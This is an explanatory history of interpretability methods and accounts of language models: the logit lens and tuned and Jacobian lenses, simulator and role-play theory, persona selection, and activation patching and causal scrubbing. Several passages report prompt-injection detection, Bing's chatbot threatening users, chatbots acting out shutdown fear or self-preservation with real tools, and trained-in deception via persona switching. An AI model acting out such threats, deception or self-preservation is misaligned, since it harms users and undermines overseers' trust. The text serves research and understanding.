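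In a 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues read what each layer adds to the residual stream rather than the stream itself. A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors learned in training. Multiplying one of these vectors by the output matrix gives every token a score. Because the scores add, a vector that contributes 2 to a token's score multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Graduate students looked through the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and could assign about 37 percent of those tokens to a recognisable concept in GPT-2, against 16 percent for random vectors.

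This also had practical uses. Turning up ten hand-picked vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank" cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. In another experiment, the group returned to early exiting. A simple rule based on which vectors were most active saved 20 percent of the computation in the 16-layer model, and 94 percent of the time it stopped at a layer that already had the final answer. The savings would be harder to get in GPT-2, because in a 24-layer version 34 percent of predictions reached their final top token only at the last layer, and another 24 percent in the two layers before it. So the "pretty good guess" that nostalgebraist saw in the middle of the network often isn't the final one.

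The 2022 paper cites the group's own earlier work for the readout, not the post. The attribution is odder in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), which extended the approach to all of a transformer's main weights, including those of the attention heads. It presents the residual stream as a view that Anthropic researchers popularised, and a footnote says that nostalgebraist originally introduced it. The next paragraph describes projecting the hidden state at every layer onto the vocabulary, which is the logit lens, and credits this to LM-Debugger, a 2022 software tool that Dar and Geva had both helped to build. At least one author therefore knew of the post, but the paper credits it for the background idea and not for the method. That looks more like careless citation than concealment, since the footnote points readers to the post.

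### Where the lens failed, and the tuned lens

nostalgebraist was also among the first to find the method's limits. A second notebook, added to the post in May 2021, tried it on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It did badly on GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout helped only partly.

Belrose and colleagues found more failures. In BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They also measured the lens's bias in GPT-Neo, where it gave some tokens more probability on average than the model's final output did, and others less. This bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A bias this large makes it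 hard to interpret the changes between readouts as updates based on evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict them in advance.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's vector into the form that the final layer expects:

TunedLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ can rotate or stretch the vector, and b_ℓ shifts it. In the invented example, suppose the middle layer stores the first two entries in the opposite order from the one the final layer expects. The plain lens then wrongly decodes (5, 1, 3) as "floor". A matrix that swaps the two entries produces (1, 5, 3), and the lens then assigns "mat" a probability of 72 percent.

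Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the true next word, while the model itself stays fixed. A translator trained on the true next word might learn to predict text by itself, and the readout would then show results the model had not computed. A translator is much smaller than the separate output layers of 2016. For the smallest GPT-2, it would need a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers instead of 50,257 by 768. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

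The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its readouts predicted text better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depended on the same information as the model. They found the directions that mattered most to the lens at one layer of a Pythia model and erased them from the model's activations. These directions tended to matter most to the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

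They then tried to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants text telling a model to disregard its instructions. On five of nine tasks, a detector that used only the tuned lens's readouts was perfect or nearly perfect, and the plain lens usually did worse. But a simpler method, using activations from one middle layer, did better than the tuned lens on two tasks and worse on only one, so these results aren't a strong argument for using the tuned lens as a detector.

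Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist with inventing the logit lens and thank nostalgebraist for "discussions leading to this paper". They also mention that, at the same time as their improvement to the lens, Din and colleagues proposed a similar method.

In 2026, Anthropic published another successor, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes it as a refinement of the logit lens. It also multiplies x_ℓ by a matrix before the usual readout. The matrix is computed by measuring how small changes at layer ℓ affect the final layer at the current and all later positions, then averaging over a thousand prompts. The lens therefore picks up words that the model is disposed to say at some point, not only next. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readouts included "halfway" and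 "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. According to the review, the Anthropic paper claims that both lenses can find where the model keeps some of its intermediate results, and that the newer lens does so better.

### Why the post kept its citation

Four papers from 2026 cite only nostalgebraist where they introduce the method:

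- *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find where models lose the right answer when counting letters.
- *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies it to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and cautions that a readable value isn't necessarily one the model uses.
- *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between scripts, restricts it to the last ten layers because early readouts can be poorly calibrated.
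- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites the post for the method and again for its main weakness, that middle layers may organise information differently.

Other papers also credit later work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who complain elsewhere that newcomers reinvent older interpretability methods, cite the post alongside 2022 work by Geva's group. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) credits Belrose's group with identifying a mismatch caused by applying the final normalisation to earlier layers.

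The post may have succeeded because it had little direct competition. The BERT paper came out seven months earlier, but it was about a different kind of model and ended with a trick for improving test scores. For models like GPT-2, nostalgebraist's post came four months before the first academic paper to use the readout, and that paper put it in a subsection near the end.

Runnable code is a weaker explanation. nostalgebraist's notebook let readers try the lens on their own text, and the 2021 version showed the GPT-Neo failure that the tuned lens later addressed. The notebook probably helped the method spread on the forums, where dozens of posts between September 2020 and July 2026 link to the original. But Geva's group also released code with both of its papers, and anyone with a running model can write the lens in a few lines.

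The name is the explanation that best fits the record, though a handful of papers can't settle the matter. Kao and colleagues called their version "probing by output layer", and Geva's group wrote of projecting vectors to the vocabulary. Later authors can use these descriptions without citing anybody, but "logit lens" is a coined term, which gives them a reason to cite whoever coined it. Both successors kept half of the name. Belrose and colleagues also applied it retrospectively, listing the 2022 papers by Geva's and Dar's groups as uses of the logit lens, although one of those papers never mentions the post and the other credits the post with something else.

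## Simulators and role play as accounts of language models, 2022–2026

Simulator theory distinguishes a language model from the characters in the text it produces. If a chatbot begs a user not to switch it off, then according to the theory the fear belongs to a character, and the model itself doesn't want anything. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the theory in *Simulators*, posted on LessWrong on September 2, 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023 three researchers proposed a closely related account in a preprint that cited the post, and *Nature* published the paper that November.

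The logit lens is a short calculation, so it is fairly easy to check who used it first. Priority is harder to check for the vocabulary janus offered, because people still disagree about which claims they accept by using it.

### A model that fits none of the old categories

Alignment writers had long sorted advanced AI into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools that do one kind of task. janus, then at the alignment company Conjecture, considered whether any of these categories fit GPT, a term janus used for any transformer trained to predict the next token.

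GPT differs from an oracle, which is supposed to give true answers. It learns to predict what people write, even where they are likely to be wrong, and it may continue a question with more questions. It isn't much like an agent either, since it can write a smuggler who plans every bribe along a route and then write the setback that ruins the plan if the story calls for one. It can behave like a genie or a tool, but only in the way it can behave like almost anything else in its training text.

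The post's alternative starts from how people generate text with such a model. A program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this carries a scene forward, much as the laws of physics carry forward the state of the world. janus called the model a simulator and used "simulacra" for the things it simulates, such as the people in a story.

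janus thought that researchers were wrong to conclude that GPT-3 lacked an ability after trying one prompt, because a different prompt might produce a simulacrum that had it. In janus's view, this mistake was like attributing a student's failure on an exam to the laws of physics, even though another student passes under the same laws.

The central claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. For example, a model needs skill at prediction to predict a poor chess player's moves accurately, but it doesn't have to be poor at chess itself. So training can improve the model's predictions without making the model or its characters better at pursuing goals.

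Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus thought this view could mislead, because an agent that cared about accurate prediction would have reasons to make its text easier to predict and to resist being switched off, and GPT's training doesn't reward either. During training the model predicts text that already exists, so its predictions can't affect what it has to predict next.

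janus contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network. One such generator, trained to draw anime characters, always posed them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator had some control over what the second network got to judge.

This is an argument about the training objective, so janus limited the claim to models that are "inner-aligned", in Hubinger's sense of having learned what their training rewards. The argument is weaker for today's chatbots, because companies train them further with reinforcement learning, which does score text that the model has written.

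### What readers took the post to claim

The post was very popular, with more than 600 points on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the site, later reviewed it and judged its core thesis wrong, relying on an argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. The writer could easily produce the list by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it, which is very hard if the primes are large. Predicting a writer can therefore require abilities that the writer never used, so it's misleading to think of the model as playing the writer's role.

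Rohin Shah, who had proposed the name "goal misgeneralization", thought the post was broadly right. Shah condensed it into a rule of thumb that one should work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far and expect the model to write what that process would write next. The rule fails on the primes if taken literally, but Shah considered it a good first approximation for base models, which are trained only on prediction. Habryka replied that the rule merely restates the training task, and that one could equally "predict" the game-playing program AlphaZero by finding the move most likely to win.

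A third commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that readers were confusing two statements. Steiner defended the first, that the text is the state of the simulated world and the model supplies the rule for getting from each state to the next. The second is that the model predicts text by keeping an internal picture of the Earth and running it forward. The forum's own definition encourages the confusion. According to the tag page *Simulator Theory*, a language model simulates a distribution that amounts to "the mechanics underlying our world". Shah called this a clear overclaim. Shah didn't remember any such claim about a model's internals in the post itself, and said that any such claim based only on the post's evidence would be overconfident.

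### The chatbot that never chose an object

Chatbots are awkward to describe without words like "knows" and "wants", which are misleading if meant literally. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested saying that the chatbot plays a character who knows and wants things. A hidden passage before each conversation describes a helpful assistant, usually with some sample dialogue, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages extend that description and can eventually outweigh it. Novels and film scripts in the training data supply other characters for the model to play, including the rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to save itself. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently played both, more or less, when it declared its love for one user and threatened others.

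An actor usually knows in advance who the character is, and a language model makes no such commitment. So Shanahan and colleagues added a second metaphor, in which the chatbot maintains a "superposition" of all the characters that fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others. (This has nothing to do with the overlapping directions that interpretability researchers call superposition.)

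"Role play with large language models" explains this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the possibilities are a cat, a dog, a goldfish and a piano. The chatbot says the object is alive, which rules out the piano, and has fur, which rules out the goldfish. When the user gives up, the chatbot reveals that it was a cat. But if the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may say it was a dog, which it couldn't do if it had settled on a cat at the start.

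The three researchers noted that a chatbot could easily overcome this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Many current models reason in text before they answer, so the example fits them less well than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023.

The same account distinguishes three ways in which a chatbot can say something false, and a user can tell them apart by asking repeatedly:

- If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely each time the software regenerates them.
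- If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answers will hardly vary. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as world champion.
- If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also be stable, but they will depend on what the listener knows. A chatbot acting as a crooked car dealer should lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose it.

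A chatbot that seems to fear for its survival is, on this account, playing a character with that fear, since most of the characters in its training data who say "I" are human. It's not obvious whether such a character would try to save the servers, the program that is talking to all users at once, or only the present conversation. Shanahan and colleagues didn't find the role-play explanation very reassuring, because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm, such as costing someone money, even if it is only playing a role.

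### The post and the paper compared

The preprint cites the post twice. When introducing the second metaphor, it describes a chatbot as "a superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters (Janus, 2022)". Later it describes the model as a simulator "capable of stochastically generating an infinity of simulacra (Janus, 2022)". The bibliography gives the post's exact date and identifies LessWrong as an "online forum".

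| Question | *Simulators* | Shanahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What has goals? | The characters, not the model | The same, though the characters only appear to have them |
| Is anyone behind the mask? | No, and "roleplayer" wrongly suggests that someone is | No, but "role play" is still a useful simple metaphor |
| Why wouldn't the model have goals of its own? | Its training doesn't reward influencing what it has to predict | No argument from training |
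| Which systems does the account cover? | Any model trained purely to predict, on text or other data | Chatbots built on base models |
| How can it be tested? | By trying other prompts | By regenerating answers and varying what the listener knows |
| What are the dangers? | Mostly left to later posts | Acting out deception or self-preservation with real tools |

The three researchers left out the comparison with oracles and genies, the prediction orthogonality thesis and the speculation about superintelligence, none of which their readers needed. More importantly, they left out the condition about inner alignment. janus had argued that a model would lack goals *if* it had learned what its training rewarded, but they wrote flatly that the simulator has no agency of its own. They were more careful about later training, writing that its effect on their account was unclear and that the line between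 simulator and simulacra might start to break down.

They also cite a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell for the picture of text branching into many possible stories, and a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo for the influence of characters in the training data. The twenty-questions example and the tests for deception, which make the idea easy to check by prompting a model, aren't in janus's post.

The post is cited so openly that there is little to dispute. The *Nature* version gave academics a conventional reference. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for example, lists that version by volume and page.

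### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, published a similar account in December 2022 in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claimed that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers, roughly and partially, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text. He also claimed that these inferences then shape what the model writes, as a person's intentions shape what the person says.

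Andreas tested both on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not identify their authors. After training on these articles, a small network wrote new ones in similar proportions, with 31 percent fitting the first kind of author, 33 percent the second and 36 percent only the third. A linear readout of the network's activations five tokens into an article identified the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, 89 percent of its output was in that author's style.

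The network as a whole had no consistent opinions, although many of its articles expressed them. This is very close to the distinction between simulator and simulacrum, and Andreas uses the phrase "agent simulation". But he also makes a claim about what happens inside the model, which researchers can test by examining its activations. Shanahan and colleagues expressly took no position on whether a chatbot represents its possible characters internally.

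Andreas doesn't cite janus's post, and nothing suggests that he had read it. He thanks reviewers for EMNLP, a language processing conference, for comments on early versions, so he must have had a draft well before December, quite possibly before the post appeared. His paper looks like independent work done at nearly the same time, and it includes a demonstration, though only on a toy problem.

For real models he relied on other people's results. In a 2017 study, researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing the neuron's value at one extreme or the other made the network write glowing or hostile reviews. In another study, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers to trick questions from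 about 38 to 58 percent, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it below 20 percent.

### From simulacra to personas

The accounts of 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned base models. By 2025 most people were using models that companies had trained further to play one particular character, the helpful assistant. In *the void*, an essay first published on Tumblr and linked on the Alignment Forum in June 2025, nostalgebraist (2025) asked where that character came from. Its central argument is that developers had specified very little about the assistant, so models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people were writing about chatbots. In a reply to a reader, nostalgebraist borrowed janus's terms, treating the language model as the simulator and the assistant as a simulacrum.

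janus commented under the essay, as did Hubinger and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic. Eight months later Marks and two colleagues gave the general idea another name. The persona selection model, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, define it, says that a model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

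Marks and colleagues write, "We claim no originality for the ideas presented here". They credit Andreas, janus, a 2023 paper by Hubinger and co-authors, Shanahan's group, Steven Byrnes and nostalgebraist, and say they contributed by naming the idea, collecting evidence for it and working out its consequences. Contact between these people is publicly documented. Hubinger, for instance, gave janus feedback on a draft in 2022 and gave Marks and colleagues comments on theirs.

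Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Surprisingly, the models then began to express a wish to harm people, even in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code.

An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose the model starts out giving the Assistant a 99 percent chance of being well-meaning and a 1 percent chance of being malicious. A malicious assistant slips in a flaw half of the time, and a well-meaning one does so once in a thousand. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

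(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

If the user had *asked* for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability would stay near 1 percent. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the code was the same.

Other results show that further training does more than reweight the characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user* who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. In a pure simulator,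 the Assistant's preferences should not affect how a user's coin lands.

Marks and colleagues therefore leave open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme, in what they call the operating system view, which is essentially janus's, the model runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, in the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model is an alien agent that only wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the model has a simple mechanism for switching personas. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, for example, it could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The switch would deceive the user even though no character had lied.

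They report that the persona model seemed to predict behaviour no worse during 2025, even though companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year, but they did not measure this. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports the contrary impression that assistants' characters were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable.

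### Dating an idea that has no experiment

janus, whose report of oddly narrowed outputs from a tuned GPT-3 raised a priority question of its own, didn't claim to be the first person to say that GPT simulates people. The post says that the word was already in casual use. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release that the model was like a "chameleon" that could take the shape of many agents, and it reproduces a short forum post from 2019 on what a much better GPT-2 might do. A later edit adds *Social Simulacra*, a paper that had appeared as a preprint in August 2022, as the first published work janus had seen that discussed GPT in these terms. What janus did claim to be new, as far as janus knew, was treating the simulator as a distinct type of AI that ordinary machine learning could produce.

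Readers of *Simulators* never agreed on what its idea was, and who had it first depends on the answer. Many people who had spent time with GPT-3 probably already believed Steiner's modest version. Shah thought the main points had been obvious to them, and said that janus agreed. nostalgebraist reacted similarly at first, but in a later review credited the post with naming a mistake that nostalgebraist had noticed in other people's reasoning but couldn't describe precisely. The ambitious version, about a world running inside the network, would have been new, but janus didn't demonstrate it, and the post may not even assert it.

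Assigning priority by experiment also gives a strange answer. The neuron that tracked reviewers' moods is good evidence that a text predictor can represent an author's intention, and its discovery predates both 2022 accounts by five years. But its discoverers were studying sentiment, and it was Andreas who presented their result as evidence about simulated agents.

The words are easier to date. The role-play paper cites janus beside the word "simulacra", so the source of that term is clear. But "simulator" was an ordinary word, chosen partly for its existing meanings, and later writers replaced it with "role play" and "persona", whereas both successors to the logit lens kept part of its name. Marks and colleagues cite "Andreas, 2022; janus, 2022" when they introduce personas. The order is alphabetical and doesn't show that the forum post came out three months before the paper.

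## Activation patching, causal scrubbing and the older causal methods, 2001–2025

Activation patching tests what a part of a neural network does by copying some activations from one run of the network into another and seeing how the output changes. Academic work on this method came before the forum posts, whereas for the logit lens and simulator theory the forum posts came first, or nearly so. Statisticians had worked out the comparison behind activation patching by 2001, and academics who study language models were using it on neural networks by 2020.

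In 2022, a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a later paper. That December, the AI safety group Redwood Research posted a related method, causal scrubbing, on the Alignment Forum. The post didn't mention similar academic work that its authors already knew about.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's own effect from the effect that passes through the aspirin, which is the "mediator". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, used this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). (The copy on arXiv dates only from January 2013, so its stamp is no guide to priority.)

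Write Y(x, z) for the patient's outcome, where x is 1 with the drug and 0 without it, and z is the amount of aspirin. Z(1) is the amount the patient would take with the drug, and Z(0) the amount without it. Then:

- total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- natural direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- natural indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

To measure the indirect effect, a doctor would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Nobody can normally do this, because the doctor would have to treat the patient, record how much aspirin they took and then return them to their untreated state. Pearl therefore worked out when ordinary data are enough to estimate the effect.

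The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero, since the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works. Anyone who tests the parts of a network one at a time can run into the same problem.

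Pearl's definitions had their own precedent in the work of the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it "natural". Pearl cites them and calls their criterion "essentially the same". He added, among other things, a definition of the effect that travels along any chosen set of routes between cause and outcome. Interpretability researchers measure much the same effect in networks and call the method "path patching".

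### What ten attention heads did to a nurse

The otherwise impossible experiment is easy to run on a neural network, because a researcher can repeat the same input any number of times and set any activation to any value. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2.

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find out which neurons carried this effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set a neuron to the value it would have had if the word had been "man". The neuron corresponds to the aspirin, and the resulting change in the ratio gives the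 neuron's natural indirect effect.

They ran this kind of test on 2,873 sentences about professions. In an untrained copy of the smallest GPT-2, the average total effect was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word vectors and the first layer.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changed "she" to "he". Here the middle layers mattered most. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and intervening on ten of them had as large an effect as intervening on all 144. The direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because nothing guarantees this in a network.

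Vig and colleagues acknowledged that they were applying a known method to a new field, and cited both Pearl and the 1992 work, so it is wrong to call their paper a "rediscovery". They claimed novelty only for using mediation to interpret deep language models, and noted that other researchers had already tried it on simpler systems.

### Adding three numbers

Mediation analysis can show that a neuron matters to an output, but not what the neuron represents. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford addressed this with causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple algorithm accurately summarises what a network does.

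*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. We might suspect that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at some location L, and then adds the third. To test this, we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6, and then replace the activations at L with those from a source input, (4, 5, 6). Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

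If we are right about L, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L stored only the first number, it would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network made no use of L, it would still be 6. Formally, the hypothesis about L holds if, for every pair of inputs,

network(base, with L from source) = algorithm(base, with sum from source).

A probe, a small model trained to read information out of activations, could also find the sum at L, but it could do so even if the network never used the sum. The swap changes the output only if the network uses the sum.

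The swap itself comes from an earlier paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which studied whether BERT had learned how "not" reverses an inference. Dancing implies moving, so not moving implies not dancing. After training on standard data for this kind of task, BERT was right on 94.4 percent of test examples without "not" but only 2.2 percent of those with it. Further training on negated examples raised the second figure to 90 percent. Interchange interventions suggested that, for large subsets of the examples, the retrained model computed the relation between the two words and then reversed it if "not" was present.

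The 2021 paper moved on to sentences like "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea". A BERT-based model got 88 percent of the hardest test set right, and an older type of network got 46 percent. The BERT-based model partly matched an algorithm that builds up the relation between two sentences phrase by phrase, while the older network did not match it at all.

Researchers still have to guess where in the network to look, and the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess can miss real structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another approach, which builds the structure in by training a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would.

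There is little to dispute about priority among the academic papers. Vig's and Geiger's first papers both appeared on arXiv in April 2020, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite Vig and colleagues. Geiger's 2021 paper also credits the theorists who defined causal abstraction between 2016 and 2020, including Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, whose definition it uses.

### Activation patching step by step

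Activation patching performs the same swap and reports how much of a behaviour it restores. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is different.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. It might be the residual stream after layer 5 at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers carry on from the copied value.
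4. Compare the three outputs.

Researchers often compare outputs by their logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The model then considers "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run (e³ ≈ 20), about a third as likely in the corrupted run and seven times as likely in the patched run. The recovery is

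(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. In Pearl's terms, if the clean prompt is the treatment and the activation is the mediator, the numerator is the natural indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect.

Two activations might both score 0.75, for example if one feeds into the other or simply passes on its contents, so the score doesn't show that three quarters of the knowledge about the Eiffel Tower is in either one. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, which gives the same formula, warns that the score also depends on the choice of prompts. It adds that a high score doesn't show that a component is special unless randomly chosen components score lower.

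### The wrong paper in the guide

In 2022 Neel Nanda published a guide to mechanistic interpretability that became popular with newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda credited activation patching to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues on where GPT models store facts and how to edit them. They correct this in a footnote, writing that Vig's and Geiger's groups first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. They also note that Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited with it.

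Meng's version, called causal tracing, adds random noise to the network instead of using a second prompt, then copies clean activations back in to see which ones restore the right answer. Vig and colleagues had used the same copying step.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's date of 2020 is consistent with the earlier work that Vig's and Geiger's groups list, if activation patching means copying activations between inputs. The date is too late if the term covers any deliberate change to activations, because in 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues changed the internal state of a language model and measured the effect on its grammar. They calculated the change with the help of a probe and didn't copy a value from another input.

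In either case, this isn't a rediscovery. Nanda's guide credited an academic paper for the technique, just not the first one. The variety of names probably made this mistake easier. By the end of 2022, people were describing closely related operations as indirect effects, interchange interventions, causal tracing, activation patching and resampling ablation. The logit lens kept its citation partly because it had one memorable name, but a newcomer who searched for "activation patching" was unlikely to find "interchange intervention".

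### Scoring a whole explanation

Patching usually tests one part of a network at a time, while an explanation of how the network does something makes claims about many parts at once. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), by researchers at Redwood, describes a method for giving the whole explanation a single score.

A hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. It therefore implies which activations a tester could replace without changing the behaviour. Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Our hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

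If the input is (5, 6, 7), we should be able to replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 there too. We should also be able to replace C's activation with one from any input. If either swap makes the answer wrong, part of the hypothesis is wrong.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once. It starts from the output and works backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on whatever that part supposedly represents. For parts that supposedly don't matter, it picks any input. It then does the same for everything that feeds into the parts that matter, so the final output can combine pieces of dozens of inputs.

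The score is the share of the model's performance that survives, measured by its loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

loss recovered = (chance loss − scrubbed loss) / (chance loss − normal loss).

One of Redwood's tests used a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. "Chance loss" in this test was the loss after shuffling the correct answers. The researchers thought that three attention heads were mainly responsible for the model's judgments. Two checked that the string started with an opening parenthesis and had as many opening as closing ones, and the third checked the nesting. Adding a detailed account of the first two heads gave a score of 88 percent, and adding one of the third head gave 84 percent. Adding both gave 72 percent, since a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and so has more chances to fail.

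The second test covered induction, which lets a model that has already seen "Harry Potter" predict "Potter" when "Harry" comes up again. The usual explanation is that one head labels each token with the token before it, and a second head finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies it. This explanation recovered only 35 percent. The researchers raised that to 86 percent with several changes, such as letting the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

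They replaced activations with real ones from other inputs, whereas earlier studies had often used zeros or averages. Saying that part of a network doesn't matter for a task usually means that it carries no relevant information about the input. But later layers may still depend on its activations staying in their normal range, and setting them to zero can break the network for that reason alone.

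The scores proved hard to interpret. A few months later, one author admitted in a comment to being "pretty confused" about what they meant. Buck Shlegeris, also an author and possibly the one who wrote that comment, later wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris added, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations".

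### Where scrubbing and causal abstraction part ways

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev published the most detailed comparison of the two methods, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, on the Alignment Forum in June 2023. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had also co-written the scrubbing post, and the three thanked both Geiger and Lawrence Chan, the scrubbing post's first-named author, for discussions and feedback.

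Both methods represent an explanation as a small diagram of a computation, together with a map from the diagram to parts of the network. The researcher swaps activations between inputs and checks whether the output matches the diagram's prediction. Both methods usually compare only final outputs, so an explanation with invented intermediate steps can pass if those steps never affect the output.

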